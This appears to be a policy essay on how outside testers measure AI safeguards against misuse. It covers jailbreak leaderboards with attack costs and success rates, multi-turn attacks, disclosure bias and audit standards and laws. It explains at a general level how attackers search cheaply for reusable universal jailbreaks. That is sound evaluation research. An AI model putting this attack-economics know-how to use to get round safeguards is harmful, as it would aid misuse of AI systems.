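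FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. Trying every attack on every request would have taken over two million prompts, so FAR.AI dropped any attack that failed on more than half of a small sample.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average spend per jailbreak found | Expected cost of finding one, by domain |
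|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

Both cost columns come from the random attacks. The ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

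The test conditions differed slightly, but the differences probably favoured the models that were jailbroken. For example, FAR.AI first tested Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning level and the other two at a high one. A higher reasoning level generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

FAR.AI also made each request ten times without a jailbreak, which gives a figure that AISI left out of its Trends Report. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini and Sol each complied with one, and Fable 5 complied with none. No model complied with any of the 180 requests that made the harmful purpose plain, so Grok seems to detect bad intentions better than dangerous content.

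### Judging the answers

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a successful attack. FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand and agreed with the model's grades on 89% of them. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

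Those misses make the 75% threshold hard to meet. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and wouldn't count as universal. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. This may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed the threshold there. The developers' systems also blocked most biology requests before the model could answer.

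The hand-labelled sample is of little use for checking the judge on the best-defended models. It included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, but after a second review FAR.AI counted none of them as a successful jailbreak. Those answers therefore couldn't be used to test whether the judge misses real successes, and nobody knows how often it would miss one against Fable 5 or Sol.

FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check the attack plans it got from the same four companies' chatbots. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each plan was usable and took under 12 hours to get. This is compatible with FAR.AI's results, because GAO needed only one plan per platform and tested in the spring, before Fable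 5 and Sol came out. But GAO's detailed results identify the platforms only as A to D, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which plan.

### What the price means

FAR.AI's "cost to jailbreak" is the amount an attacker with FAR.AI's tools should expect to spend running the model before finding one universal jailbreak. AISI's comparable measure is expert time.

If each request to the cooking chatbot costs 10 cents, someone with a long list of tricks could first try each one on eight dessert requests. If at least four succeed, they try that trick on 95 more to confirm it is reliable. If one trick in 20 works and all the others fail the first check, they will spend an average of $16 on first checks and $9.50 on the final one, or $25.50 in total. If only one in 200 works, the total rises to $169.50. FAR.AI also raises its estimate when the successful attacks are near copies of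 each other, since copies give an attacker fewer separate chances.

The headline "under $300" uses a simpler measure, FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Expected cost is more relevant to someone who wants just one jailbreak, and for Gemini it is above $300 in every domain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI used the simpler measure to call cyber Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but by expected cost it was the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near copies, or only just reliable enough to count. The launch post also overstates the $58 result as covering every domain, when $58 bought, on average, a jailbreak that was universal in at least one.

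The dollar amounts also depend on the attacker's method. Without the quick check, the expected cost rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and as much as $6,200 for Gemini. These figures exclude the work of building the tools. The ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts because the order of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

The $14,200 for a model that "held" is a calculated attack cost, not a fixed budget that the model survived. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, so it had no success rate from which to calculate a cost. Instead, it calculated what an attacker would spend at the highest success rate reasonably compatible with finding nothing. The result depends heavily on the size of the search. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many random attacks and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled with no change to the safeguards.

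This also means that the leaderboard can't separate the strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, although 0DIN's counts suggested that Opus 4.8 was much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which are often more powerful. AISI's experts, for example, had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A good result in FAR.AI's test is therefore good evidence that a model can resist low-effort, ready-made attacks, but much weaker evidence that it can resist a skilled team.

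### A minimum for every developer

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets it to give usable help with the five kinds of misuse. Meeting it doesn't certify that the model is secure. A developer whose model fails hasn't matched defences that competitors already use. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal activity.

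In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic could fairly argue that no model would meet a standard that forbids every jailbreak. xAI and Google can't make the same argument here, because two competitors passed. They can't easily blame the cost of testing either. The whole random search on Grok cost about $3,700 ($58 for each of 63 jailbreaks), which xAI could afford before every release. Building the defences takes longer, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest ones to more than a year of work.

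*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards, and FAR.AI's standard is a useful candidate. But people could still disagree about what counts as "reliably", and FAR.AI both writes the standard and judges who meets it. The standard also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests, whereas the index from Artificial Analysis does.

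FAR.AI argues that attackers will look for the weakest model, yet its first ranking contains no open-weight models. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), it had already bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain. It also used a jailbroken copy of that model to write many of the leaderboard's harmful requests. If Grok and Gemini met the standard, attackers would lose access to two leading commercial products but could still use DeepSeek.

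FAR.AI sent an unredacted report to leading AI companies before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. It didn't publish their replies, so readers don't know whether xAI or Google disputed the results or fixed anything. xAI had made uneven progress before the leaderboard came out. FAR.AI's expert found ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but safeguards in the other four domains were about as weak as before or weaker.

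FAR.AI promised to add new models as they came out. The best available evidence of what has changed since then comes from a separate ranking by the security company F5. In August, F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest among the models it had just added. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now lists a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, in third place. This suggests that xAI has improved its safeguards, but F5 uses its own tests, so Grok 4.7 might still fail FAR.AI's.

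### A 1.4% chance, a hundred times

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 54 models by the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons, and ranks them separately for biological weapons. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

Even at a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^100). At 10 cents an attempt, that would cost $10. If Gray Swan reported a 1.4% rate for a model and FAR.AI found a cheap jailbreak for it, both groups could be right, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

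Real attempts aren't independent, though. If 1.4% of attacks always work on a model and the others never do, an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen attack 100 times still has only a 1.4% chance of success, while one who tries 100 different attacks has about a 76% chance. The second attacker, if successful, also has a method they can reuse, which is worse than one lucky answer. The 1.4% figure can't show whether an attacker would get a reusable method or a single lucky answer.

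Gray Swan's latest contest suggests that success is very uneven. Participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, averaging about 133 successes each. Some of the others probably gave up early, but the pattern also fits a minority finding methods that work and using them repeatedly.

The gap between models can also widen in longer conversations. Cisco, which sells security products, found that single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. When the attacks ran over several messages, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. A customer who compared only the single-message rates would have missed this larger difference.

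### Ranking their own clients

FAR.AI and Gray Swan also work with developers they rank. Gray Swan ran bounties on Fable 5's safeguards and tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and several developers sponsored its 2025 contest. Its tracker also includes a result for its own Cygnet. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, and its contests keep models anonymous, which makes it harder for participants to favour a company.

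FAR.AI tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and attacked a version of Anthropic's classifiers, and those two companies' models ranked highest. FAR.AI called itself independent in the launch post without mentioning this work. It also has a link to a lower-ranked company, Google DeepMind, where its chief executive used to work, according to FAR.AI's profile *Adam Gleave*.

Companies that invite outside attackers probably end up with better safeguards. This is a more likely explanation than favouritism for a result of 63 jailbreaks against none, especially since F5 also ranked Fable 5 far above Grok 4.5. These companies may also have had an advantage on this test if they had already patched techniques that FAR.AI reported to them. That advantage was probably small, because FAR.AI developed only a few of the 67 techniques itself. Still, a ranking should list the tester's work with each company next to that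 company's score.

Working without the developer's permission also limits what testers can check. FAR.AI could see when a developer's system blocked a request before the model answered, but unlike AISI with ChatGPT Agent, it couldn't switch off one layer of defence to test another. It also could test each model only after its release. It tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the model became available again with a new classifier, so the result can't show whether the safeguards Anthropic launched in June would have held.

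## How access, time, secrecy and publication change what a test shows

FAR.AI could publish whatever it liked about Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, but it saw little more than a paying customer sees. In 2025 AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's classifier, but the public learned most of the results from OpenAI. In most of the other cases too, testers who were shown more by the developer had less say over what the public heard.

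| Case | Who granted access | Version | How long | Who could publish | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Trends Report | Developers, except for open-weight models | Many unnamed systems | 10 minutes to over 7 hours per jailbreak | AISI, which left out the names | Nothing readers can trace to a product |
| Joint government tests, 2024 to 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Pre-release models, later prototypes with layers switched off | A "limited period" in 2024, months in 2025 | The institutes in 2024, mostly the companies in 2025 | Many patches and one restructured set of classifiers |
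| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | The final safeguards, or an older model behind a close copy | From 20 hours to about ten days, where published | Anthropic | A new classifier, after the withdrawal |
| GPT-6 Astra at AISI | OpenAI | Cyber classifiers off | Limited, length unpublished | OpenAI first, then AISI | No published revision in reply |
| CAISI's own reports | Developers, except for open-weight models | Public products, and some models with outer safeguards off | Unpublished | CAISI, when officials allowed it | No published fixes |
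| OpenAI's contracted testers | OpenAI | Mostly pre-release versions | Three days for Apollo, mostly unpublished | OpenAI, or testers with its approval | Some fixes before release |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Nobody | Public products | 1,500 prepared attacks | FAR.AI | No published replies from developers |

AISI's work on Astra comes closest to being an exception to the pattern. AISI tested with the cyber classifiers off and still published its own full report, but only after the release.

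### Access

A developer that chooses when to invite testers can invite them when it expects a good result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safety framework at 25% for its commitment to have third parties replicate its tests. In the framework, OpenAI promises outside testing only if it decides a release needs it, and then only "when available and feasible". The seven cases contain no sign that OpenAI has used this freedom to avoid a bad result. But the most detailed results come from companies that invite many testers, and these companies probably have better safeguards than the rest, so the record makes the industry look safer than it is.

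A tester with shallow access can't see which layer of safeguards blocked a request, so they will abandon some attacks that nearly worked and then truthfully report finding no jailbreak.

Testing with deep access, such as AISI's attacks with account bans switched off, can make a system look more vulnerable to criminals than it is. This is a smaller problem than limited access making a system look safer than it is, because developers usually explain that the testers had special help. They have less reason to explain that a failed attack might have succeeded with more help.

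A developer could also give testers a version that behaves better than the one it sells. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines cut their emissions when they detected a test. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done this. But many of Fable 5's testers attacked an older model protected by a close copy of Fable 5's safeguards, and readers had to trust Anthropic about how close the copy was.

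### Time

Short tests often give false reassurance but rarely raise false alarms. A jailbreak is real no matter how quickly a tester finds it, but a tester who finds none may have stopped too early. If AISI had stopped testing Model B after five hours, it would have reported that the safeguards held.

Even the deepest investigations have been brief. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and there was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

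More time seems to help testers find problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Even three weeks of one person's time is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size.

Old results can also make a product look less safe than it is now. If OpenAI's later update to GPT-5.5 worked, the product now resists attack better than AISI's six-hour figure suggests.

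### Secrecy

A non-disclosure agreement limits what the tester can say but leaves the developer free to announce any result it likes, so readers hear mostly good news. If AISI spent a month attacking a system and failed, the developer would surely ask to publish that. But if AISI succeeded on the second day and the developer patched the flaw, both might keep quiet about it.

The terms have improved since METR's first tests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. For a May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Under these terms, a company can still make a published conclusion look weaker by withholding the evidence for it.

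Testers may also hold back to protect their future access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the field's own standard can't remove this pressure. It's hard to know how much the pressure matters, since there is no record of what testers decided not to write.

### Publication

The direction of the bias depends on who publishes. Developers tend to make their own safeguards look strong, and CAISI's choice of subjects makes American developers' safeguards look better. AISI's decision not to name developers helps the weakest at the expense of the strongest. Security vendors gain from alarming results, so their bias is toward making safeguards look weak.

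Developers also leave out details that readers need to judge a result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. There were seven criteria that no report met. For example, none specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Without specifying this, a company can present almost any score as consistent with what it already believed.

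### One pass out of how many?

Suppose the owner of the cooking chatbot hires an outside tester to try to get past its dessert safeguards. Before the test, you think the safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong safeguards pass such a test 90% of the time, while weak ones pass 30% of the time because testers sometimes miss flaws.

In a hypothetical group of 200 chatbots, 100 have strong safeguards and 100 have weak ones. On a test of those safeguards, 90 of the strong group and 30 of the weak group pass. If you read that one of these chatbots passed, the chance that its safeguards are strong is 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%.

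Now suppose the owner hires three testers who work independently, and publishes only the best result. A strong chatbot fails all three tests with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%, so nearly every strong one passes at least once. A weak chatbot fails all three with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, so about 66 of the 100 weak ones also pass at least once. The chance that a chatbot with a published pass is strong is now 99.9 / (99.9 + 65.7), or about 60%.

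In both cases, the announcement is that an outside tester found no way past the safeguards. A reader who doesn't know about the other two tests will be 75% confident in the safeguards, when the evidence supports only 60%. With ten tests instead of three, the evidence would support about 51%, and the pass would give readers almost no information.

The owner, who has seen all three results, knows much more.

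| Results of three tests | Chance the safeguards are strong | What the owner publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 96% | One pass |
| Two passes, one failure | 56% | One pass |
| One pass, two failures | 6% | One pass |

I made up the pass rates, and real testers aren't independent. They share techniques, so weak safeguards that survive one tester are more likely to survive the next, and choosing the best of three results helps the owner less. There is also no evidence that a developer has hidden a failed test in this way. The closest examples in the seven cases are unpublished results, such as the US government's findings on Fable 5 before its launch.

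If the owner had to disclose how many tests it had commissioned, readers could correct for most of the distortion caused by unpublished failed reports. Someone who saw one pass out of three tests, for example, could guess that the other two had failed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators record a plan before testing begins and justify any later changes. If an outside body kept a public list of those plans, readers could easily see when a result was missing.

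### The case for confidentiality

Publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, and publishing test questions lets developers train on them. According to the AI Security Institute, even the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which argues for maximum transparency, would withhold hazardous test data and jailbreak details.

Trade secrets are also a concern. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers working inside a company may accidentally see sensitive material. Some of these testers also work for the company's competitors.

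The threat of refusal is harder to answer because AISI's access is voluntary, so a company that expects public embarrassment can decline testing. In 2025, mostly confidential testing found dozens of vulnerabilities and led to many fixes, which made users safer whether or not they heard about it. If the choice were between thorough private tests and shallow public ones, it would be reasonable to prefer the private ones.

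But developers could publish much more without giving up any of this protection. They could state how many hours the testers spent, what access they had, how many tests the company commissioned, whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, and whether anyone attacked the system again after the fix. None of this would show an attacker how to break in or a competitor how to build a classifier. Developers could add the template from *Audit Cards* (2025) to their system cards. It is based on a survey of 28 earlier works and covers the auditor's identity, the scope and method of the test, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and any review.

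Publishing even this much carries a small risk. Attackers who read that a tester broke a model in six hours learn that a day's work might succeed. Waiting to publish until the developer has had time to fix the flaw would remove most of this risk.

Such a short list also seems unlikely to drive developers away. OpenAI gave AISI early access to Astra after news of the six-hour GPT-5.5 jailbreak was public, and Anthropic published AISI's own account of its progress against Fable 5. These are only two examples, though, from the two companies that cooperate most.

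Security concerns can be a reason for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can protect its secrets better when testers work in its offices, on its machines, than when it sends material out to them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not delay safety-critical evaluation.

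### Standards that testers wrote

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published its minimum conditions for third-party evaluation, called AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it asks for versions of a model with and without safeguards, discloses what it received and for how long, and never accepts payment that depends on its findings. Developers may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also tells readers when a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

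AEF-1 therefore helps most with secrecy and publication. It can't give testers more access or time, but readers do learn how much of each the testers had.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in September 2026, just after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, which means letting them work inside the company with access like an employee's. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for access equal to that of highly privileged staff, limits on non-disclosure agreements, a time limit on redactions and protection from retaliation. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the chief executive of FAR.AI. It sets no minimum length for an assessment, whereas Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

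These terms bind only companies that accept them. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the time of the test, so it misses people who have just left or are about to join. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" on this point. METR disclosed the talks itself, so a careful reader could have learned of them. Still, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and the forum could easily copy that rule.

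Another gap is that AEF-1 lets a developer's competitor hold a stake in an assessor, as long as the assessor discloses it. This may apply to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and may still hold the stake.

Funding will be harder to fix than the checklist. Bak-Coleman objected in an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), that many of the forum's members share donors and exchange staff with the AI industry. This overlap is partly unavoidable while so few people know how to do this work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they wouldn't depend on the companies they test.

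### Grading the audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, wants to grade outside checks instead of setting a single minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. When a company says "externally tested", a grade would show readers how much access and time the testers had. It would do less about secrecy, and it would not force a company to publish a bad result.

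The levels are still a proposal. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI, but it roughly matches existing practice, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. A company could therefore earn a respectable-sounding grade without changing anything. The higher levels would be much more useful, but they require a company willing to open its internal systems for long periods.

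### Protecting people who test without permission

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who attack a released model without an agreement risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Researchers have called since at least 2024 for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. This would mostly remove the limit on what outsiders can say and protect the access they already have, but it wouldn't give them unreleased models or let them inspect the classifiers.

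The potential gain is large because there are many such testers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts thousands of people willing to evaluate models, far more than any company employs or hires.

The main difficulty is telling testers from attackers, because both send the same harmful requests. If anyone could claim good faith afterwards, OpenAI's account bans would be much less effective. Registering testers in advance would help, but someone would have to decide who may register, and testers would be much less independent if the developer decided. As of April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described safe harbours as a proposal.

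### What laws and codes require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is already in use, commits the developers who sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". This weakens a developer's power to refuse all outside access, though the duty applies only under specified conditions. The code calls for appropriate access but doesn't specify how much. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, which suggests that those terms also needed clarification. A duty to have a model evaluated doesn't by itself make the results public.

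Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside scrutiny. Its SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but developers will still choose the auditor. The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements, including those on its published safety framework, and an auditor could do that without trying to break any safeguards. A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of model releases, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between June and November 2026.

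California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets the state designate qualified verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register by 2029. These laws may help buyers tell a serious tester from a poor one, but they don't directly remove the limits that access, time, secrecy and publication place on what a test shows.

Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five verifiers. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen in Connecticut if a verifier misses a flaw and someone gets hurt, because the company could use the mistaken result in its defence. But some legal benefit may be the only way to get companies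 to volunteer.

Kalkar and colleagues describe two federal proposals that would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license most of the assessors, and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Assessors could then criticise a company without fearing a ruinous lawsuit, but careless assessors would be protected too. The draft would also override some state laws, which could weaken existing rules.

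Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an assessor should be able to return, and publish, a verdict of "insufficient evidence", a useful rule that could go into any of these laws. At present, a developer that withholds information may get a cleaner report because the tester finds less. Under this rule, that developer would not get a pass.

### Statutory powers for AISI

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of independent checks on safety claims. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

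The government had already moved some way towards such powers. In October it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. The clause treats developers as suppliers to critical services such as energy companies, so it's less clear how much it would help with a model nobody has bought yet.

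Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models it could lose. Smith cites GovAI research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no law requiring frontier AI testing, so such a law can't explain its 7%. Stricter rules may partly explain the EU's higher figure, though Europe differs from Britain in many other ways.

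Ministers also worry about losing access. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access to models before release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He argued that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it acted alone. The government wants an international agreement first, through its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

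Reynolds's argument is somewhat persuasive for a country that makes up a small part of the market, but less so if the EU and several American states are asking for similar things. A legal right to see models would give AISI access that a company couldn't withdraw, and probably more time. But the US government could still forbid an American company to hand over a model. The right also wouldn't determine what the public gets to read, since CAISI has a more powerful government behind it and still publishes little about American safeguards.
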